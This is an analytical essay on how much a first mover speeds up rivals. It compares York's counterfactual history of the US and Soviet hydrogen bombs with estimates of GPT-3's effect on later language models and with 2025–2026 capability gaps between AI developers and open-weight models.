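In early 1951, Ulam thought of using an atomic bomb to compress a separate container of fusion fuel. Compressed fuel loses heat more slowly, so it can keep burning. Teller then proposed using radiation from the atomic bomb to compress the fuel. This became known as the Teller-Ulam design, and the first large hydrogen bombs used it. The table gives the main dates, with explosive power in megatons (millions of tons of TNT).

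| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1950 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb |
| March 1951 | Teller and Ulam report their design |
| November 1952 | The United States tests Mike (10 megatons) |
| August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb that uses some fusion (about 0.4 megatons) |
| March 1954 | The United States tests Bravo (15 megatons) |
| November 1955 | The Soviet Union tests its first superbomb, in the megaton range |

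York counts a bomb as a superbomb only if a small atomic explosion can set off an arbitrarily large fusion explosion. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 does not qualify, and it was probably weaker than King, a half-megaton, purely atomic bomb that the Americans had tested the previous November. The observed gap between the two countries' superbombs is therefore three years, from the American Mike test to the Soviet test of November 1955. But Mike weighed more than fifty tons, and no aircraft could have dropped it. For bombs that an aircraft could carry, the gap was about twenty months, from the American Bravo test to the same Soviet test.

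### York's alternative worlds

York assumes that the United States follows the committee's advice in 1950 and the Soviet Union ignores it. In this scenario, the Soviets still test the same intermediate bomb in August 1953, and the alarmed Americans start a crash programme. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test, so an identical one would have produced an American superbomb in the spring of 1956. York thinks it might have taken several months less, because the Americans would have had better computers, the results of a boosting test and three more years of theoretical work.

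The two worlds differ only in the Soviet date. In the "most probable" world, the Soviets cannot learn from Mike, so they test a superbomb in 1957 or 1958, after the Americans. In the "worst plausible" world, they manage without Mike and test when they did in reality. (York once gives that date as August 1955, evidently a slip for November.) York does not calculate the delays in the last row of the table, but they follow from his dates.

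| | What happened | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| Delay to the first superbomb anywhere | none | 2.8 to 3.4 years | 2.8 to 3.1 years |

The difference between the two worlds depends entirely on how much the Soviets learned from Mike. York thought they learned a lot, because Mike proved that there was a much better way to build a hydrogen bomb than the one they tried in August 1953, and its fallout may have contained clues to how it was done. Judging by the pace of earlier Soviet work, he thought such a big and novel step would probably have taken them some years longer without this help.

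The world's first superbomb comes about three years later in both worlds, so the delay hardly depends on this premise. The premise does affect which country gets the bomb first. In the worst plausible world, the Soviets might have led by up to five months. York did not think this lead would have mattered much, since going from a first test to a large stockpile takes years. In 1955, the Americans had about 3,000 atomic bombs and the Soviets about 200.

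Neither world covers the case in which the United States never built the bomb. Even in the most probable one, the Soviets see an American superbomb explode before they finish their own. If the Americans had stayed out for good, the Soviets would have lacked that help too. They needed until November 1955 even with whatever they learned from Mike and Bravo, so they probably would not have finished earlier without it, unless the American programme had also misled them. The correction to the observed gap is then zero or more, so the absence delay is at least three years. Those who said the Soviets would get the bomb anyway were probably right, but an American decision to stay out would still have delayed the first one by several years.

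York thought those years could have been valuable. Stalin died in March 1953, and Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both more interested in limiting arms than their predecessors had been. York put the chance that they would have agreed to stop the superbomb at much less than even, but he thought such an agreement would have been valuable enough to justify a small risk.

### Clues in the fallout

Hirsch and Mathews argue that the Soviets may well have got the secret from Mike's fallout. They rely mainly on Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos during the war. Compressed fuel produces neutrons at very high density, and heavy atoms that absorb many of them turn into forms that hardly occur in nature. Scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. Bethe thought competent Soviet physicists could have inferred from such atoms that the fuel had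 been compressed. He also thought they would have needed about three years to analyse the fallout and build a bomb.

Bethe said the British had learned the idea this way, from samples of Soviet fallout that the Americans gave them, but he admitted that he could not prove the Soviets had learned it the same way. *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (1991) argues that evidence about neutrons would not have been enough to reveal the design idea.

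The Soviet laboratory report *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) casts more doubt on the theory. It describes a study, conducted from March to June 1954, that was the first comprehensive Soviet analysis of radioactive dust from American tests. The Soviets had collected some of Mike's debris, but not until March 1953, and it had only about a hundredth of the radioactivity needed for a thorough analysis of the bomb's heavy materials. Uranium-237, one of the best signs of a fusion explosion, has a half-life of 6.75 days, so less than one part in 200,000 would have remained after four months. Some other isotopes last much longer, but the Soviets had very little material in which to look for them.

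Collecting samples was difficult even in 1954. Soviet aircraft with special filters flew about 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China, and collected about a hundredth of the expected radioactivity. The Soviets therefore probably learned very little from Mike's fallout.

The Soviets may have learned more from the tests of 1954. The Americans took just under twenty months to get from the Teller-Ulam report to the Mike test. If the Soviets took as long to get from the idea to their own test, they must have had the idea by about the end of March 1954, four weeks after the Bravo test. Soviet participants also date it to that spring. But flights over the Soviet Union had detected no increase in radioactivity by 20 March, and the laboratory typically analysed its samples about twenty days after an explosion. Any clues in the fallout would therefore have reached the designers at about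 the time they had the idea, or later.

The size of the American explosions is a simpler explanation. When Soviet scientists planned their sampling, they assumed a bomb of 17 megatons, about forty times as powerful as their own of August 1953. That difference was enough to show them, without chemical analysis, that the Americans had found something better. York's argument does not depend on whether they learned this from Mike or from Bravo, because neither test would have taken place by then if the United States had held back.

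The Soviets might also have found the Teller-Ulam design without any help, since they had probably found an earlier American design and its fuel independently. In August 1946, Teller proposed a bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and heavy metal, and a year later he suggested lithium deuteride as the fuel. Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues used a similar layered design and the same fuel in the bomb they tested in August 1953, before the Americans had tested any device with that fuel. Klaus Fuchs, the best-known Soviet spy at Los Alamos, had left two months before Teller proposed the layers.

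German Goncharov joined Sakharov's group in 1952 and helped develop the bomb of November 1955. In *Thermonuclear Milestones* (1996), he attributes the pace in both countries largely to mathematics, because physicists had to be able to model extremely complicated processes before they could develop the necessary ideas. On this account, news of an American success would have saved the Soviets less time than York supposed, because they would still have had to do the modelling. As a Soviet weapons designer, Goncharov had an obvious reason to stress Soviet ability, but the layered bomb supports his account. York's estimate of 1957 for the first Soviet superbomb without Mike is therefore more believable than 1958, and his worst plausible world is more likely than he allowed.

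### Whether the design would have come without the crash programme

York's American dates also depend on the assumption that a programme starting in August 1953 would have found the Teller-Ulam design about as quickly as the real one did. Bethe's secret 1952 history of the programme, which Hirsch and Mathews obtained, makes this doubtful. Bethe attributed the design to a series of accidents and said that none of the steps was obvious. In his view, the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to give up on the hydrogen bomb.

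One of the accidents concerned George, a test in May 1951 that used radiation from an atomic bomb to heat and compress a small amount of fusion fuel. The designers had considered two other mechanisms, and Bethe thought it was largely an accident that they chose the one that pointed towards the answer.

*Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (Goncharov, 1997) makes the discovery look less accidental. In 1946, Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had already proposed using radiation to compress fusion fuel in a device to ignite the original Super. The designers of George based it on that proposal. Teller later called it a miracle that nobody had thought of the new design sooner.

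The crash programme seems to have supplied only part of what the discovery required. The Americans decided to test George after the first Soviet atomic bomb, and they kept the test in their plans even after the calculations had turned out badly. A programme with less political support might have dropped it. But Ulam made his contribution while trying to improve atomic bombs by using one to compress another, and the committee had wanted research on better atomic bombs to continue.

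If Ulam's work had led to the Teller-Ulam design by August 1953, a crash programme starting then might have needed only the twenty months it took to get from the design to Mike. The first American superbomb would then have come in April 1955, before York's earliest date. But if the discovery had taken two years longer than it did after Truman's decision, the bomb would not have come until the spring of 1958. A range of three years is more realistic than York's seven months. At the late end of that range, the Soviets might have been first by more than two years, and York's reassurance about this case would depend almost entirely on the American stock of atomic bombs.

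An early discovery could also have ended American restraint. Oppenheimer later said he could not imagine the committee writing its 1949 report in the same tone if it had known what he and his colleagues knew by early 1951. He called the new design "technically sweet" and thought that when scientists see something like that, they build it first and argue afterwards about what to do with it. If the United States had renounced the Super and Ulam and Teller had still found the design, some of the people who had recommended renunciation might have changed their minds.

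### Proof, leaks and alarm

York's premise combines two ways a first success can speed up rivals, who learn from it that the technology works and from leaks how to build it. The demonstration effect is only the speed-up from learning that it works. A leader can also alarm its rivals into spending more. None of these three effects would occur if the leader were absent, but a leader that builds in secret may prevent only one of them.

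The best-known leak is that of atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs passed the Soviets critically important information on how to design and build the bomb. In September 1944, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, told the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria that he was reviewing about 3,000 pages of new intelligence. After the war, a physicist who joined the intelligence service's atomic department found about 10,000 pages in its safes. According to stories told in the Soviet programme, Kurchatov checked his physicists' calculations against the stolen papers and told the physicists to try again if the two disagreed.

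Hirsch and Mathews estimate that Fuchs saved one or perhaps two years, while Rhodes's and Holloway's estimates for Soviet spying as a whole are two or three. Yuli Khariton led the design of the first Soviet bomb, and in *The Khariton version* (1993) he and Smirnov reject the claim that intelligence, not Soviet physicists, was responsible for it. Both views can be right, because a team may save two years by checking its work against somebody else's answers and still do most of the work itself.

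These estimates cover only the leak, not Hiroshima's proof that a bomb could work or the alarm it caused. Stalin gave the Soviet bomb top priority two weeks after the attack. If the first atomic bomb would have come six to ten years later without the Manhattan Project, as the evidence suggested, the project brought other countries' bombs forward by two to six years. Espionage accounts for perhaps one to three of those years on the Soviet side, and the proof, the alarm and what the Americans published openly may explain the rest.

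According to York, most American atomic scientists expected in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. The Soviets took four years and six weeks. Few of those scientists can have allowed for a spy at Los Alamos, so the accuracy of their forecast is some evidence that the Soviets could have built the bomb nearly as fast without the leak. But the forecast may have been right only because the scientists also overlooked some of the Soviets' difficulties.

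The leak about the hydrogen bomb may have hurt the Soviets as much as it helped them. Bethe thought Fuchs's information on the Super was misleading because it described the design that failed in 1950, and he hoped the Soviets had wasted a lot of effort on it. Hirsch and Mathews conclude that Fuchs could have given them only mistaken assumptions and incomplete calculations. Goncharov's history shows that Fuchs knew more than that. Fuchs and von Neumann applied for a patent on their radiation device on 28 May 1946, less than three weeks before Fuchs left Los Alamos. Fuchs passed a description of it to Soviet intelligence in 1948, but the Soviets did not build on it successfully until 1954. The Americans had the same proposal in their own files and took five years to recognize its potential.

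Part of the leak was misleading, which is a reason for some caution about the minimum delay of three years. If Fuchs's information led the Soviets to lose time on the wrong design, they might have saved some time had there been no American programme to spy on. But Teller's group pursued the same design for years without a spy's help, so the Soviets might well have made the mistake themselves.

Alarm affected the Americans at least as much as the Soviets. The Soviet atomic test prompted the proposal for a crash programme, and Fuchs's confession in January 1950 helped persuade Truman to turn the work into an all-out effort six weeks after his first order. That winter, an American general, Herbert Loper, suggested that the Soviets might already be producing hydrogen bombs and might have as many atomic bombs as the United States. At the end of 1950, the Soviets had five atomic bombs and the Americans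 had 298.

Sakharov doubted that the Americans could have reduced the Soviet effort by holding back. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do, that nothing would have dissuaded them, and that they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This is a strong objection to the hope that the Soviets would have honoured a pledge, at least while Stalin was alive. It does not affect York's dates, because in both of his worlds the Soviets ignore American restraint and carry on.

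The Americans could limit leaks about the hydrogen bomb, but they could not hide a ten-megaton explosion. The committee had pointed out in 1949 that they could not be sure the bomb worked without exploding one. The science administrator Vannevar Bush therefore urged the Secretary of State to postpone the Mike test and first seek an agreement with the Soviets not to test hydrogen bombs. Each side would have known at once if the other broke the agreement. Both could have kept designing bombs without giving the other proof that a superbomb worked. The United States went ahead with the test three days before the 1952 presidential election.

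## How far GPT-3 moved the date for large language models

The American tests proved that a superbomb was possible. In May 2020, the AI company OpenAI gave its competitors a similar but milder proof by publishing a paper on a language model called GPT-3. Two years later, Ben Cottier tried to estimate how much sooner such models arrived because of it. In his study, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, diffusion means the spread of a technology from its first developer to others. The models it covers are long out of date, but Cottier gave the reasoning behind each number, so anyone can redo the calculations.

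### Why GPT-3 surprised people

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts numbers called parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that this was ten times as many as any earlier model of its type had. The largest models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in about two years, but no single step had increased the size by much more than a factor of five.

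GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, and differed mainly in scale. Earlier models usually needed further training on thousands of examples for each new task, while GPT-3 could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its instructions.

Some researchers had doubted that making language models larger would keep improving them. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, doubling model size had recently improved the best score by only 1.5 per cent. One team concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the record from 68 to 76 per cent without being shown any examples, and to 86 per cent when given some. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, notes that participants found it remarkable that such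 abilities came merely from making the model and its training data bigger.

OpenAI had some reason to expect this. In January 2020, its researchers published scaling laws, which predict how a model's errors fall as its size, data and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) increase. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues wrote in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) that GPT-3 achieved the predicted gains with an order of magnitude more compute than earlier work. The jump looks smaller in the data Cottier used, where in January 2020 Google's chatbot Meena had already used about a third as much compute as GPT-3.

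### How far ahead of the trend it came

One way to estimate GPT-3's effect is to ask when a model of its scale would have appeared if the field had continued at its earlier pace. Cottier extended the trend in training compute for models published before GPT-3 until it reached GPT-3's level, about 3 × 10²³ operations.

The result depends on which models are included. Cottier tried five trend lines, some for language models only and some for AI in general, and they reached GPT-3's level between 9 and 75 months after its publication. The weighted average delay was 25 months. Cottier left out the 75-month result when calculating how widely the delays varied, but kept it in the average. Without it, the average would be 19 months.

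An average trend describes a typical notable model, and GPT-3 was one of the most expensive to train. Many models had used about ten times as much compute as the trend line for their date, so Cottier also estimated when the line for language models would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. That date was July 2020, two months after GPT-3. The line rises tenfold every 15 months, so allowing for such models cuts the estimate from 17 months to 2. Allowing for a factor of three instead of ten would have given an estimate of about 10 months.

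Cottier also asked a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories toward such models about a year early, but said it was hard to be sure. Cottier counted this as an estimate of 12 months.

The combined estimate gives the average trend a weight of 30 per cent, the upper edge of the trend 50 per cent and the researcher's judgement 20 per cent:

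0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

Cottier rounded this to 11 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 17 months. The table shows the results for other weights.

| Weighting | Average trend (25 months) | Upper edge (2 months) | Researcher (12 months) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier's | 30% | 50% | 20% | 11 months |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 13 months |
| Trend weights swapped | 50% | 30% | 20% | 15.5 months |
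| No average trend | 0% | 71% | 29% | 5 months |

The average trend contributes 7.5 of the 10.9 months, although its weight is only 30 per cent, and Cottier thought it probably gave too late a date. Cottier gave the most weight to the upper edge, considering it closest to what experts would have expected. A reader who accepts both judgements could reasonably choose a figure well below 11 months.

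The interval is too narrow as well. Cottier gave each of the three estimates a margin of 10 months either way and combined them by treating their errors as independent, which reduced the margin to 6 months. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the margin stays at 10 months and the range is 1 to 21 months. Cottier acknowledged that the interval should probably be wider for this reason. The 10-month margin is also only one standard deviation of the trend-line results, which would normally cover about 68 per cent of cases instead of 90.

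Even a perfect trend line would show only how early GPT-3 came, not how much later an equivalent model would have appeared without OpenAI. The data include OpenAI's own earlier models, and the trend might have been slower without them. A model at the upper edge of the trend also needs someone willing to pay for it. Cottier thought GPT-3 came early mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend more than its rivals, and estimated that compute cost about $12 million for the final training run and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts.

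### Correcting the gap to Gopher

The other way to estimate the delay is to look at what the rivals did. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher in November and December 2020. Cottier considered it the first model better than GPT-3, so the observed gap, counted from the GPT-3 paper, is seven months.

Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. Adding those six months to the seven gives an absence delay of 13 months, with a range of 8 to 25.

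Cottier did not do this addition. The study instead estimates that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, another developer would have taken six months to find either a model like GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it. Cottier reused this figure from the estimate of how much GPT-3 sped up its rivals, but the two should be the same only if a rival caught up on the day the paper came out. A shorter wait might make sense for the scaling laws, which somebody could have found before building a large model. For the model itself, 13 months fits Cottier's other numbers better.

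The agreement between the 13 months and the 11 months from the trend mostly shows that Cottier's judgements were consistent with each other, because the two figures are not independent. Cottier started from the 11 months when estimating the speed-up and reduced it to six, partly because a former Google engineer had not found GPT-3 surprising. If the trend had put GPT-3 two years early, Cottier's estimate of the speed-up would presumably have been larger too. The researcher's remark about a year also influenced both results.

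The match also depends on whether one compares the dates when training finished or the dates of publication. OpenAI and DeepMind both waited months before publishing, and Cottier could only guess that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019.

| From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained (October 2019, a guess) | Gopher trained (December 2020) | 14 months |
| GPT-3 paper (May 2020) | Gopher trained (December 2020) | 7 months |
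| GPT-3 paper (May 2020) | First comparable model announced (May 2021) | 12 months |
| GPT-3 paper (May 2020) | Gopher paper (December 2021) | 19 months |
| GPT-3 paper (May 2020) | Meta's open replication (May 2022) | 23 months |

The 13-month figure runs from the publication of GPT-3 to the training of Gopher. With the same six-month correction, the delay is 20 months from training to training and 25 months from paper to paper. The trend method used publication dates throughout, so its estimate should be compared with the 25-month figure, which is more than twice as long. The first comparable model announced was HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean company Naver, 12 months after the GPT-3 paper. Those 12 months include no correction for what Naver learned from the paper.

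A delay of about a year is still a sensible central guess, but this evidence fits anything from a few months to two years.

### What the rivals were doing

DeepMind was already working on larger language models before the GPT-3 paper came out. Geoffrey Irving, last author on the Gopher paper, joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019 and told Cottier that colleagues began scaling up soon afterwards. They wanted the models for AI safety research. Irving said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", but did not specify whether this came from inside knowledge, the paper or the publicity. His account supports the claim that DeepMind would have built such a model without GPT-3, but suggests that it would have done so later.

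Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, said that somebody else would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale. Google had the resources to do it even before OpenAI, but Turc could not say when it would have done so, or whether it would have been a priority. Cottier also concluded that DeepMind and Google had enough engineers, data and computers, and mainly lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with scale. If so, they benefited from GPT-3 mainly by seeing both points demonstrated.

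A senior OpenAI employee said in an interview that the company had deliberately delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months, partly out of concern about speeding up progress towards general AI. The wait was tense, apparently because OpenAI worried that another laboratory would publish first. Cottier quotes the interview from *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, and guesses that the paper could have been ready four months earlier.

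Nobody else announced a comparable model for another year, so OpenAI could probably have waited much longer and still been first. Another developer may have had a similar model and kept it secret. Cottier thought this less likely than not, because that developer would probably have published an improved version within six months, and none did. This is weak evidence, though, since DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year.

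If DeepMind had been the first to build a model like GPT-3, its secrecy could have further delayed when the public and other laboratories learned of it. On the corrected estimate, DeepMind would have had such a model in about June 2021. If it had then waited a year to publish, as it did with Gopher, other developers might not have learned of the result until mid-2022, unless a company such as Naver had reported a similar one sooner.

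Cottier's estimates all concern withholding papers in 2020, with OpenAI still in existence. If the company had never existed, there would have been no GPT-2 in 2019 either. Rae and colleagues based Gopher on GPT-2's architecture, with two modifications, and Nvidia had modelled its own large language model on GPT-2. Irving and others who moved from OpenAI to its rivals might have joined those rivals sooner, which would have partly made up for the loss of GPT-2. On balance, OpenAI's absence would probably have caused a longer delay than its silence about GPT-3.

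### Withheld code and free publicity

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters or the code used to train it. Meta set out to reproduce the model and share its version with researchers on request. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) took most of their settings from the GPT-3 paper. Their model, OPT-175B, roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 language tasks, but it lagged when both models got examples in their prompts. Cottier counted it as a successful replication because its average accuracy was only about 2 per cent lower than GPT-3's. After readers objected that OPT-175B was much worse in practice, Cottier said this judgement had probably been too generous.

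The 23 months before Meta's release are a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy. Meta wasn't working on the replication for most of that time. The project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and the paper came out four months later. Waiting also made the job cheaper. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $1.7 million, a seventh as much as GPT-3's, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient.

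Cottier estimated that Meta would have finished reproducing GPT-3 two weeks earlier (90 per cent interval one to six weeks) if OpenAI had released its training code. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that was also trying to reproduce GPT-3 but got only as far as a 20-billion-parameter model, would have saved two months (one to six months). A lack of ready-made training data delayed the group by perhaps another four weeks. The settings in OpenAI's paper probably helped these efforts. Cottier thought that publishing such settings saves about 8 per cent of the compute needed to copy a model (1 to 20 per cent).

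Withholding the code therefore slowed the smaller followers more than the larger ones. It probably made little difference to the absence delay, because DeepMind and Google had their own code.

Rethink Priorities ranked publicity as the factor that most sped up other developers. OpenAI had written the GPT-3 paper in a deliberately dull style, and for about six weeks few people searched for the model online. OpenAI kept the code secret but let outsiders with access show what the model could do. In July 2020 they began posting examples of it writing working computer code, and within two weeks searches rose from 1 or 2 per cent of their peak to the peak itself.

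Cottier could not separate the effects of this publicity, the paper, and gossip between laboratories, so the six-month speed-up covers all three. Publicity could have mattered, since DeepMind began training Gopher about four months after searches peaked. Cottier thought that a developer experienced with large models could plausibly prepare and train a model like GPT-3 in that time.

### Whether later models would have been late too

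Delaying GPT-3 by a year would not necessarily have delayed everything that followed by a year. Suppose a later model needs two years of work after somebody demonstrates GPT-3, as well as chips that go on sale in December 2022. If the demonstration comes in May 2020, the developer finishes the work in May 2022 and waits until December for the chips. If it comes 11 months later, the developer finishes in April 2023, when the chips are already on sale, so the later model is delayed by only four months. If the chips had gone on sale in mid-2023, there would have been no delay at all.

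Falling costs could also have made up for some of the delay, since developers who started late could have skipped some expensive steps. By the time Meta trained its copy, better chips had made training much cheaper, and researchers at DeepMind had found a more efficient balance between model size and data, which Cottier thought would cut the compute cost by another factor of three.

But a delay can also grow. If GPT-3 persuaded investors to pay for larger models and chipmakers to expand production, its absence would have delayed the chips too. In the example, the chips would then have gone on sale after December 2022, and the later model could have come the full 11 months or more late.

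Cottier studied nine models, most of them about as capable as GPT-3 or somewhat better, and stopped collecting evidence in 2022. Those cases can't show whether the delay would have shrunk or grown. That would require knowing what held up each later model, especially whether its developer was waiting for chips, money or proof that the next step would work.

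## What the gaps between AI developers show in 2025 and 2026

Ben Cottier had to estimate the gap behind GPT-3 from a few papers and a guess about when OpenAI had finished training it. Researchers can now follow such gaps month by month, because developers release models often and testers score them on the same tests. But these observed gaps still need the same kind of correction.

### The leading companies, and China

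Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Not every model is run on every test, so the index estimates test difficulty and model ability together, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (2025).

OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150 on this index. The table shows when four other developers first released a model that scores at least as high.

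| Developer | First model to match GPT-5 | Release date | Time after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3.4 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 6.0 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 8.0 months |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 months |

The scores have margins of error of several points, so these times are rough. For example, Anthropic released a model in November 2025 that scores only a tenth of a point below GPT-5, and counting it as a match would cut Anthropic's gap from 6 months to 3.6.

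The gaps between the three leaders then narrowed. OpenAI matched Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days and Anthropic after 79, and on 5 February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released models with almost the same score. If one of the three had stopped at that point, another would probably have reached the same overall score within weeks or a few months.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, scores them on its own index. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put OpenAI's best model at 60 in late April, with Google and Anthropic both at 57. By July Anthropic led, but OpenAI was within one point and Moonshot within three, at about a third of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

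The gap between countries is longer. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch figures cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Epoch counts from public release. ChinaTalk would add two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

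### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access. The date of the first open-weight model with a dangerous capability matters a good deal because nobody can withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them.

Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* reports that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

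Epoch treats an open-weight model as level with a higher-scoring model unless its score is significantly lower, meaning that measurement error can't explain the difference. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. At that pace, 8 points is about eight months of progress, twice the lag that Epoch finds under this rule.

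Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, takes the scores at face value in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from the release of the earlier closed model that scored at least as high to the publication of the open model's weights. Artificial Analysis keeps revising its main index, so Raschka uses a fixed version of another of its indices. Most of the lags are between two and six months. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the lags include 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 64 for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

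These lags are measured when the open-weight model is released, and they keep growing each day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models with 337 points, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. The closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched was by then 93 days old.

The AI company Doubleword forecast in its post *Prediction* that somebody would release an open-weight model at the frontier on a specific day. Nobody did. The post's own data supported a better forecast, because the average lag behind closed models across 18 tests and indices had stayed just under five months for the whole period studied. The lag in coding had fallen from fifteen months to one or two, but on most other tests it had grown somewhat. This fits the opinion in the newsletter Interconnects that open models are always catching up, because the best closed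 models keep making new kinds of task possible.

Other estimates conflict on whether the lag is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put it at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four.

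The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so the private figure is probably a better measure of general ability. The same analysis finds the smallest gap in January 2025, while *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, finds the largest, nearly ten months, in December 2024. Both can be right, because a single release by the Chinese company DeepSeek narrowed the gap that January.

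The lag also depends on hardware. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated it at 4.4 months, but Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that this figure applies to models running in data centres. Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below, so somebody with modest equipment is much more than four months behind.

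### How much seven months is worth

Developers now make more progress in a month than they used to, so a gap of the same length can mean a larger difference in ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

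If a follower is g months behind the leader on this trend, the leader can do tasks 2^(g/3.6) times as long as the follower can. For a seven-month gap, the factor is 3.9. The table compares this trend with the slower doubling time of 5.5 months that Mozilla had fitted to closed models a few months earlier.

| Gap | Factor if task length doubles every 5.5 months | Factor if it doubles every 3.6 months | Follower's task length when the leader's is 27 hours (3.6-month doubling) |
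|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.2 | 13 hours |
| 7 months | 2.4 | 3.9 | 7 hours |
| 13.5 months | 5.5 | 13 | 2 hours |

The commentator thezvi made the same point in *On Kimi K3*. He guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind the best closed models, a smaller gap than its predecessors had, but added that "the months are denser now". His estimate is twice Raschka's figure for the model, mainly because thezvi thought it did better on tests than it would in practice.

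A builder may therefore be right that rivals are only a few months behind and still have a much more capable system than anyone else. Absence delay depends on the gap in months, but the leader has to decide on precautions while nobody else has comparable experience.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025.

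The gap shrinks to 46 days if measured from 5 December, when OpenAI released the full version of o1, which R1 roughly equalled. DeepSeek had also previewed its reasoning model in November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI hid o1's intermediate steps, so rivals could not easily train on them. But everyone learned from the announcement that the approach worked, and that the results improved with more training and more time to think. One forum commenter offered the plausible opinion that many researchers had been tinkering with the idea, but that it took OpenAI's demonstration to make others put vast resources into it.

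However, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning method behind R1 in February 2024, so it already had part of what it needed. Without o1, it would probably still have built a reasoning model, but perhaps with less urgency and less computing power. If o1's announcement saved DeepSeek six months, OpenAI's absence would have delayed reasoning models by about ten months, unless another company, such as Google, had built one sooner.

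DeepSeek may have done more to spread reasoning models than the developer that released one first. It published R1's weights and described how it had trained the model, and its chatbot showed users the full chain of reasoning. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* credits R1 with setting off a wave of open-weight releases by Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot. Looking only at when reasoning models first appeared would miss most of DeepSeek's influence.

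### Autonomous hacking

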